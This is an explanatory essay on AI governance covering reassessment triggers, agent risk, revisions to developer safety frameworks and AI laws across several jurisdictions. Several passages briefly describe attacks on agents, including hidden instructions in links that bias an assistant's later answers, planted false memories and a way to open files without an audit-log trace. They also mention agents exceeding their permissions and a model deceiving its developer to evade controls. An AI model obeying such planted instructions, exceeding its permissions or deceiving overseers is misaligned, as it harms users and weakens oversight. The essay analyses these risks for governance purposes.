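
A measured gain in capability is a more relevant trigger for a new assessment. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, or after six months of other improvements. The rise is counted from the last full assessment, so a series of small increases can add up to a new one. If each release adds 50%, the total rise is 3.4-fold after three releases and 5.1-fold after four, which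 exceeds the threshold.

But a company can notice a gain in capability only if it is already testing. In August 2026, after a few days of internal tests on its Astra model, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. It published that conclusion the next day, before releasing the model, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A capability trigger would not have helped the employer with the hidden instructions, because the software's abilities had not changed.

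Incidents provide evidence from real use, but usually after someone has suffered harm. Staff also have to recognise which reports matter. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) records over 11,000 submissions to the company's security response centre in 2025, more than 600 of which became full AI safety or security cases. Reassessing a product after every report would leave a company little time for other work, but if it waits for proof of serious harm, it will often act too late.

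These triggers fail in different circumstances, so it makes sense to use several and act on whichever comes first. Anthropic combines its regular reports with extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic decides what counts as significant, but an employer could add a simpler rule and reassess its hiring tool whenever the tool gains access to a new system.

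### Why agents are hard to assess

AI agents can undergo many of these changes at once because they act through tools with little supervision. Microsoft acknowledges that evaluations of individual models and static assessments work less well for agents. An agent's risk depends on which tools it has, what it may do with them, what it remembers and how it combines its actions.

The number of possible action sequences grows quickly as an agent gains tools. An agent with 10 tools can use them in 1,000 three-step sequences (10³). An eleventh tool raises that to 1,331, adding 331 sequences that nobody has tested. Most will be harmless, but in one the agent might read a confidential file, summarise it and send the summary to a stranger.

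Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 50-step task without a mistake only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). An assessor who tested only single steps would get a much more favourable impression. Agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but they can't undo others, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file.

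If a company adds memory to an assistant it has already assessed, a weakness that could previously affect only one conversation can affect the user for months. Microsoft's researchers describe attacks they call "AI recommendation poisoning", in which someone hides instructions in a link, often behind a button that offers to summarise a page. The instructions can tell an assistant to keep favouring a certain product in later conversations.

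### Microsoft's rebuilt standard

Microsoft wrote its first Responsible AI Standard in 2019 and updated it in 2022. It added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and separate guidance on subjects such as memory and agents in 2024 and 2025. The 2026 rewrite has core requirements, which apply to every model, platform or application, and scenario requirements, which apply only in particular cases, such as agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. Microsoft can now change the rules for agents without rewriting the rest of the standard.

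Microsoft also added a chapter for teams that deploy other companies' AI applications. These teams must consider likely misuse, document the residual risk and their reasons for going ahead, and plan how to respond to incidents. They also record the intended use and known limitations in an internal register. Later reviewers can compare this record with how people use the application.

Microsoft developed new threat modelling methods for agents, which cover misuse of tools, agents gaining permissions they should not have, false memories planted by attackers, and agents interfering with each other. Its controls include a separate identity for each agent, limits on which tools it may use, logs of its actions, and human approval for sensitive steps. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes this as a move towards continuous governance, in which a company monitors a system and can interrupt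 it, instead of only assessing it before release.

This suits agents better than a yearly review, though it matters when the agent has to ask for approval. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, asks before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. A user who tells it to deal with the whole inbox may therefore have approved many actions without seeing any of them.

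An older control can also stop working when a company introduces AI. External researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in Microsoft's central audit log, which records what users and administrators do. A second logging system recorded the activity, so Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in it. The company found no evidence that anyone had been harmed, and fixed the fault. A company with only the central log would have had no record of the activity to search.

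It is too early to know how well the new standard works. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, or about ten every working day. It also reviewed more than 450 sensitive uses, over 30% of which related to agents or similar systems. To handle this volume, employees answer a few factual questions and software assigns the relevant requirements. Microsoft has added quality checks because a wrong answer could place a risky product under lighter requirements. These totals do not measure how often a review changed or stopped a release.

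### What agent rules leave out

NIST published its framework in 2023, before companies used agents widely, and included no separate requirements for them. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to single agents and groups of agents, and in February 2026 it launched an initiative on agent standards. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is also working with Microsoft on ways to detect attacks on agents. Most of this work concerns security and compatibility between agents, so it would help less when an agent causes harm without being attacked, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

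Developers' own frameworks have a related gap. In Stelling and colleagues' study, seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for considering how a finished model could become more capable through further training, tools and other additions, which turn a model into an agent.

Responsibility is least clear when agents from different companies interact. For example, an applicant's agent might negotiate a salary with an employer's agent. Even if each developer has tested its own product thoroughly, neither has tested the two agents together, and neither would know if the other company changed its agent overnight. Limits on what each agent may agree to would contain some of the damage without requiring anyone to predict how the two will behave.

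### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that when a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Microsoft's human resources teams handled 20% more cases after they began using its Copilot assistant. Suppose another company saw the same gain and cut its staff until the remaining advisers, with the assistant's help, could just handle the original number of cases. If the company then found a serious fault and switched the assistant off, the advisers could handle only 83% of those cases (1/1.2), leaving about one in six unanswered. Switching it off during the pilot would have caused almost no disruption, but the company might not have found the fault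 by then.

The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than others. A developer can replace a model on its own servers within days, whereas a city cannot quickly move a motorway. But software becomes harder to withdraw once a company has reorganised its work around it. Sometimes people also foresee a technology's effects but fail to act on them.

Collingridge's answer was to put less faith in forecasts and keep decisions easy to reverse. An employer could keep enough trained recruiters to work without the hiring tool and avoid a contract that ties it to one supplier. Staged releases follow the same idea. Microsoft offered Copilot Cowork to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June. Three months is long enough to find many faults, but not harms that take years to develop.

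The dilemma affects the frameworks too, because a developer writes its promises before it knows what its models will be able to do. By the time it knows, keeping a promise may mean giving up a valuable release.

### When a revision weakens a framework

A company that never revised its framework would eventually use outdated tests for outdated threats. But revising also gives it a chance to drop a promise that has become burdensome. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had loosened some commitments without a clear explanation. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold partly as doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress, but later referred only to a substantial acceleration "from historical rates". Such changes are hardest to interpret when they come shortly before an important release.

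Even a company that explains a change openly may be weakening its framework. It also matters whether keeping the old promise would soon have required the company to give something up, and whether anything else now serves the same purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made changes that raise these questions.

| Subject | Earlier position | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on persuasion | Tracked as a severe risk | Not tracked in the Preparedness Framework, but "harmful manipulation" appears in a separate document |
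| OpenAI on competitors | No clause allowing weaker requirements | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable controls |
| Anthropic on pausing | Would not train or release dangerous models without adequate controls | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Anthropic on competitors | Might lower its required controls if rivals lacked equivalent ones | Separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry |

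### OpenAI's changes

The first version of OpenAI's framework rated persuasion as critical if a model could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interests. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), instead tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm.

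Mowshowitz accepts that other teams, and society in general, should handle moderate persuasion risks. But he argues that society could not cope with a model at the old critical level, and that a preparedness framework should track risks long before they become problems. There is also some reason to be suspicious of the timing. OpenAI had already rated recent models as medium for persuasion, and the first version of its framework did not allow it to release a model that remained above medium after controls. A rating one level higher could therefore have blocked a release, though this does not prove that OpenAI dropped the category for that reason.

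The category that OpenAI removed from its voluntary framework has since partly returned in a different form. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, includes harmful manipulation among its risk tiers. OpenAI (2026) says this document explains how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

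AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* drew attention to the clause on competitors. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set conditions for using it. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its controls more protective than the rival's. The public announcement is a useful safeguard because outsiders could notice if it were missing, but they could not easily check OpenAI's judgement of the overall risk.

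*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, finds the revised framework more sensibly organised and welcomes its attention to models that might act against their developer's wishes inside the company. But the post objects that OpenAI doesn't say how certain it must be that its controls work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### Anthropic's changes

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and it keeps the old versions online with a list of changes. It still listed version 3.4 as current in December 2026. Some revisions made the policy stricter. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. In April 2026 it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, to request outside reviews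 of its Risk Reports.

Other revisions loosened the framework. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its Level 3 controls, it stopped requiring security at that level to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees would be able to steal a model, and that outsiders were more likely to misuse one by getting around its filters. That reasoning may be sound, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as Anthropic had to meet it.

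The largest change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had ruled out training or releasing models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate controls were in place. The company now says it cannot promise this alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

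Whether that is right depends on how much one developer's pause would raise the risk from the others, which nobody has measured. Suppose a careful developer adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and four others together add 4 points. If the careful one pauses and the others become no more dangerous, the total falls by 0.1 points. But if the others' risk rises by just 2.5%, from 4 points to 4.1, the benefit is cancelled. If the developer that paused had been adding 1 point, the others' risk would have to rise by 25% to cancel the benefit. The argument is therefore strongest for a developer that really is much safer than its rivals, but every developer has a reason to believe this about itself.

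Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations involving models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risks are contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its own controls are at least as good. It makes no firm promise for when a less careful rival is close behind, which is the situation it gave as its reason for the rewrite, but it says it would strongly consider pausing. If it relies heavily on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve.

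In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals on which it reports its progress. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who helped METR develop the original idea in 2023, explains that one aim of that idea was to force companies to work urgently on controls. The roadmap is meant to keep up that pressure. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. This is some evidence that public goals get work done, although Anthropic sets the goals, can change them and decides whether it has met them.

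In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the added transparency but points out that it still relies largely on the company's own account. GovAI also fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises a company will not keep. That is a good reason to withdraw a promise the company can't keep, but people outside Anthropic have still lost the protection of a commitment they could hold it to.

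Anthropic's thresholds have also proved hard to define. One concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic has clarified or revised its wording twice since February 2026. Under the July wording, the pace must actually double, and it must be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling. A large contribution from AI is not enough. If human researchers would have made 100 units of progress a year but slow to 50, and AI adds another 50, progress stays at 100 and the threshold is not met, even though AI does half the work. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace is likely to stay steady. That may be right, but if human researchers returned to 100 units, the pace would rise to 150 with no change in the AI.

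On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can therefore pause even after dropping a promise to do so. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's steps as voluntary, and a company that pauses by choice can also decide by itself when to start again.

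## When laws change and differ between countries

The law that governs an AI system can change while the system and its users stay the same. Microsoft warns investors that its policies may not keep pace with changing regulation. A company that operates in several places also has to follow several laws at once.

Suppose the employer with the hiring tool recruits in New York, Denver, Paris and Shanghai. It could face four kinds of legal problem:

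- Different but compatible laws. New York requires a published bias audit, and Colorado will require an explanation for rejected applicants. The employer can provide both.
- Conflicting laws. A US court orders the employer to hand over records of its hiring in Shanghai, but China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give foreign courts data stored in China without official approval. If approval does not come, the employer has to break one law or the other.
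- Postponed laws. The employer pays for its preparations, and lawmakers then move the date or rewrite the duties.
- Sudden laws and orders. A government forces a developer to withdraw the model behind the hiring tool, and the employer has days to find a replacement.

A larger compliance team can help an employer follow several countries' laws if they are compatible, but not if they conflict. The employer then needs an exemption, separate operations in each country or a willingness to leave one of them. If a law is postponed, the main change is when the employer should spend money. If an order comes suddenly, the employer needs a fallback that it has already tested.

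### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring. AI used in hiring, in lending, or as a safety component in products such as medical devices counts as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must reduce risks to an acceptable level, keep records and make human oversight possible. For some other systems, the Act requires only transparency. A chatbot's users, for example, must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine. Most AI falls below these levels and is subject to few requirements under the Act.

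The Act also covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, as shown in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

Sorting by use works well for a product with one purpose, but less well for a model that can screen CVs, write code and answer medical questions. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for these general-purpose models, and lawmakers added such rules only after ChatGPT appeared. Since August 2025, developers have had to document these models. Developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

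The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main reasons it gives are delays in the technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Those authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can start in practice only once member states have set up the authorities.

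The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. By then, a company that had gambled on a delay had saved the money a careful company had already spent on preparing. If early preparation wastes €400,000 when the law changes, and late preparation costs an extra €300,000 in rushed work when it doesn't, a company that puts the chance of a change above 43% (300/700) can expect to save money by waiting. Each postponement also weakens later deadlines, because companies come to expect another.

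The Omnibus also clarifies which older systems are exempt from the high-risk duties. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design, when all the duties apply. A provider that discovers in 2028 that its hiring tool misreads foreign diplomas may therefore have to choose between leaving the fault alone and making a change that triggers a full conformity assessment. The exemption lets customers keep tools they rely on, but it also gives providers a reason not to improve them.

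### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, concerns catastrophic risks from models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework, comply with it, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change and its justification within 30 days.

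Only the state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million each time a developer breaks its own framework. These fines let the state enforce clear promises, but they also give developers a reason to make vague ones. A developer may also weaken its framework if it explains the change in time, though that would still be an improvement on the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

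The maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. A developer could pay several fines and still profit from a release that earned $100 million. Bad publicity, or lawsuits that cite the violation, may deter developers more.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 had no reported injuries, so whether OpenAI had to report it under this law would probably have depended on whether its agents had used that kind of deception.

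### Colorado's replaced law

Colorado rewrote its main AI law before it took effect. According to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*, the 2024 act would have required risk management programmes and impact assessments, and the state had already postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked the act's enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that Morrison Foerster (2026) describes as a lighter-touch regime.

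The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies from 1 January 2027. It covers software whose output affects the outcome of decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance and several other subjects, and is more than a trivial factor in them. An employer must tell applicants that it uses such software and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, explain the software's role. Applicants can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. The last requirement is meant to counter automation bias, though an applicant can't easily tell whether a reviewer formed an independent opinion.

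Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the new law replaces internal governance duties with transparency and consumer rights, an approach much like that of a 1970 law on credit reports. This shifts much of the work of finding errors from employers to job applicants. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 100 people a year and 5% of them ask for a review, the reviews can help at most five. Goodwin expects companies to keep using AI governance frameworks anyway, to show that they took reasonable care.

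Employers still lacked final rules in the autumn. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) that these would appear only shortly before the law took effect, and asked for at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that such a statement does not bind future decisions. Three consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, asked for stronger rules. A pending lawsuit by xAI could also delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

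### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describes three sets of duties: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and broader governance for high-impact systems in sensitive areas. According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, South Korea is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that officials may extend this period.

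South Korea's fines are also small. A company that fails to label AI-generated content could pay up to 30 million won, or about $20,400, according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*. The EU's maximum for banned practices is 7% of worldwide turnover, or $700 million for a company that turns over $10 billion.

Ten months after the Korean law began, companies were still unsure what it covered. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, 김 (2026) reports that the lawyer Kang Ji-won said the law does not make clear who has which duties. Kang also said that it lacks adequate procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when AI acts by itself and causes an accident. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that amendments that took effect in July instead concerned public bodies' purchases of AI and support for people who have difficulty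 using it.

China regulates AI through separate rules for particular services. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies that serve the Chinese public to use lawfully obtained training data and to prevent content the state prohibits, including political content. A chatbot's answer about politics can therefore be legal in France but violate the rules in China. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

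| Law | Main subject | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Uses of AI, sorted by risk, and general-purpose models | Bans and model rules apply; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from the most powerful models | Applies, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Automated decisions about people | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
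| South Korea, AI Basic Act | High-impact uses, frontier models and generative AI | Applies, but the government is deferring most fines |
| China, several rules | Public AI services, content and labelling | Apply |

### Applying the strictest rule everywhere

Companies that face different laws in different countries often follow the strictest rule in every market. They need only one procedure and one training course, and people in places with weaker laws gain some protection. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide spread of European rules in this way the "Brussels effect".

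But often no single law is the strictest. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. California's rules apply only if software makes a significant decision without human involvement. They don't cover a hiring tool if the recruiter can interpret its score, weighs the other evidence and has the power to decide. Colorado's law would still cover that tool if the score affected the result. Colorado's law also covers organisations of any size, while California exempts many smaller ones.

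Where both states' laws apply, California requires companies to disclose more before a decision, including how they will decide about people who opt out. Colorado requires the more detailed disclosure after an unfavourable decision. An employer that wants one procedure for both states has to combine the more demanding parts of each state's rules.

How much extra work it takes to follow the strictest rule everywhere depends on the kind of duty. Showing a website notice to everybody takes almost none. But suppose an employer uses software that rejects 18,000 applicants a year in each of five places, and one of those places requires a ten-minute human review of every rejection. Following the rule only there takes 3,000 hours a year, while following it everywhere takes 15,000. The extra 12,000 hours may help people whom the software wrongly rejected, but the employer should compare the reviews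 with other ways of helping those applicants, and the strictest-rule strategy doesn't include that comparison.

Following the strictest rule fails when laws conflict. To test whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic group, an employer needs data on applicants' ethnicity, which European data protection law generally forbids it to process. The EU addressed this conflict with an exception in the AI Act. The exception originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, but the Omnibus extended it to companies that use such systems and to other AI. Those covered may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, but only if anonymised or artificial data would not work. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards.

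Two countries share no parliament that could write an exception like this. The employer could keep its Shanghai records and decisions in a separate Chinese business, but this would make it harder for head office to monitor the tool there.

Some state laws include clauses that avoid conflicts with federal requirements. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Colorado accepts a notice that a lender already sends under federal credit law, provided it also contains what the state requires. These clauses keep companies from having to break one rule to follow another, but when a federal contract displaces SB 53, Californians lose the protection the state promised them.

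### Grok's sexualised images

Around the start of January 2026, users of the social network X were asking xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images. Governments responded within the same few weeks, but with very different powers.

| Authority | Legal basis | Main step in January | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Power to block online services that carry prohibited content | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Access ended until 1 February |
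| Malaysia | Communications law | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Access ended until 23 January |
| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act | The regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January | Possible fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue |
| California | State laws on intimate deepfakes and child abuse images | The attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January | Demand to stop, with the threat of a lawsuit |
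| European Union | Digital Services Act | The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January | Possible fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

Indonesia and Malaysia could act first because their laws allow the authorities to block a service before settling the details. But blocking Grok cut off people who used it lawfully, anyone with a virtual private network could get round the block, and a government could use the same power to silence critics. The British and European regulators have to establish a breach before they can fine a company, which takes longer but gives the company a chance to defend itself.

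X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January and announced much wider restrictions on 14 January. By then several governments had acted or threatened to, and advertisers and the press were also watching, so nobody can say which of them prompted the change. The speed of the change shows that the company could have applied stronger controls earlier.

The EU's slower response produced a more precise rule. The Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the starting date as 2 December 2026, eleven months after the images appeared. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as general systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks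 reasonable and adequate controls. The European Union explains that controls are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, even when users try familiar ways around the controls. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or others report.

In effect, whether a control is strong enough is now a legal question, while many company frameworks leave that judgment to the company. But the ban excludes realistic images of partly undressed people if they show no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It would usually not cover a photograph edited to show a real woman in a bikini without her consent, though many of the images people complained about in January were of this kind.

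### The export-control order of June 2026

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

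A government can impose and lift an order like this faster than an ordinary law. The order takes effect within days, and the government can lift it as soon as it is satisfied, whereas the EU needed most of a year to add a ban. That speed would be an advantage if a model were dangerous.

But developers can't easily prepare for such an order unless they know what would trigger it. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reports that the government was still withholding details in early November. Developers cannot build an unpublished standard into their own thresholds, and outsiders cannot judge whether the government is treating companies equally or whether its intervention reduces risk.

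The developer's customers have even less warning. Suppose the hiring tool depended on one of the withdrawn models. At 20,000 applications a year, about 1,040 would arrive during the 19 days. The employer could switch to another model, but if it had never tested that model on its own applications, the new model might wrongly reject more people than the old one did. Two recruiters could instead read every application in about 173 hours of combined work, at ten minutes per application, if the company still employed people who knew how to screen them. For a hospital or bank that makes millions of decisions, a second model that staff have tested in advance may be the only realistic fallback.

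### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic also clashed with the US government over one of its own controls. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The rulings do not strictly contradict each other, because the designations rest on different laws, but Anthropic remains under the second designation. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company applied on 13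 October for a new hearing. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026).

The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Developers rely on the same ability to correct a filter, block an account or withdraw a faulty model. A military commander may reasonably fear that a supplier could change or switch off a system during a crisis. Running the model on the government's own computers, beyond the developer's reach, would remove that fear but also prevent the developer from monitoring the model.

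There is a good argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country defends itself. A company can also have good reasons to refuse a use if it thinks its product is too unreliable, since it may know the product's faults better than the buyer. It is harder to say whether the government may go beyond buying from another company and penalise the one that refused. If it may, other developers will learn that a control can lose them much more than one contract.

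State law would give a developer little support in such a dispute. SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a developer promised in its published framework to forbid a certain military use, then signed a federal contract requiring it to allow that use, California probably could not fine it for breaking the promise.

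### When legal compliance and low risk come apart

A company can obey every law and still run serious risks. Until December 2027, the employer can use its hiring tool in Paris without meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties, although discrimination and data protection law still apply. In New York, it can publish a poor audit result and keep using the tool. SB 53 defines a catastrophe by the harm from a single incident, so 60 deaths in 60 separate incidents would fall outside the definition, even if the same model contributed to all of them.

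Conversely, an employer in Denver that makes a fair decision but explains it after 35 days instead of 30 has broken the law but may have harmed nobody. Lawmakers have a good reason for such rules, because officials can check a date much more easily than the quality of a decision. But a company that wants to avoid fines will prioritize whatever officials can check.

Suppose late notices carry a 10% chance of a $500,000 fine, so the expected fine is $50,000. The hiring tool also misreads unusual job titles and wrongly rejects 20 people a year, but this breaks no specific rule. A manager who ranks problems by expected fines will spend the whole budget on the notices. An organisation can avoid this by listing its legal duties and its risks separately and recording which controls serve which list. It will then notice when a change in the law removes the only reason anyone had to maintain a useful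 control, as might have happened to impact assessments in Colorado.

Obeying the law can increase a risk. The EU exempts unchanged products, which discourages repairs, and collecting ethnicity data to detect bias means that data could be stolen. Neither problem means the law is a mistake, but anyone using a framework that treats compliance as proof of safety will overlook both.

### Common standards or different laws

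Common standards would save companies money, especially small ones, because understanding a law costs a firm with 20 employees about as much as it costs one with 20,000. Crenshaw makes this argument in urging Colorado to align its rules with similar federal and state ones. Common standards would also make evidence easier to compare. If every country defined a reportable incident the same way, researchers could combine the reports and find rare failures sooner.

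Severe risks strengthen the case, because a pathogen or a self-spreading cyberattack can spread beyond the country that regulated the developer badly. If one country has weak rules, developers can move there, and people everywhere bear the risk.

However, one standard means that one mistake is repeated everywhere. SB 53 defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them. If every country copied that threshold and someone built a dangerous model with less computing power, no country's law would cover it, which would be a common-cause failure among regulators. Separate laws give more protection only if lawmakers make different mistakes, and in practice they copy each other. Eichen notes that South Korea followed the EU and the original Colorado act, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Gavin Newsom offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other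 states. When one country discovers a problem, it also helps the others only if they learn of it or the developer changes its product worldwide.

Countries also have legitimate disagreements about how much risk to accept and what counts as harm. For example, a common rule on political speech that both France and China could accept would be useless to one of them. Different laws also let governments learn from each other's experiments, although few have yet collected the data needed to tell which law worked better.

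The best candidates for common standards are definitions of incidents, testing methods and record formats, because these help every government, whatever it decides to allow. California's SB 53 applies this idea on a small scale by letting the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses this route but breaks the federal rule also violates the state law. Governments can set different limits on ordinary harms such as wrongful rejections, because the people who bear the risk mostly live under the law that permits it. For harms that would cross borders, countries need at least a shared minimum standard, since no country can protect its own people by regulating only its own developers.
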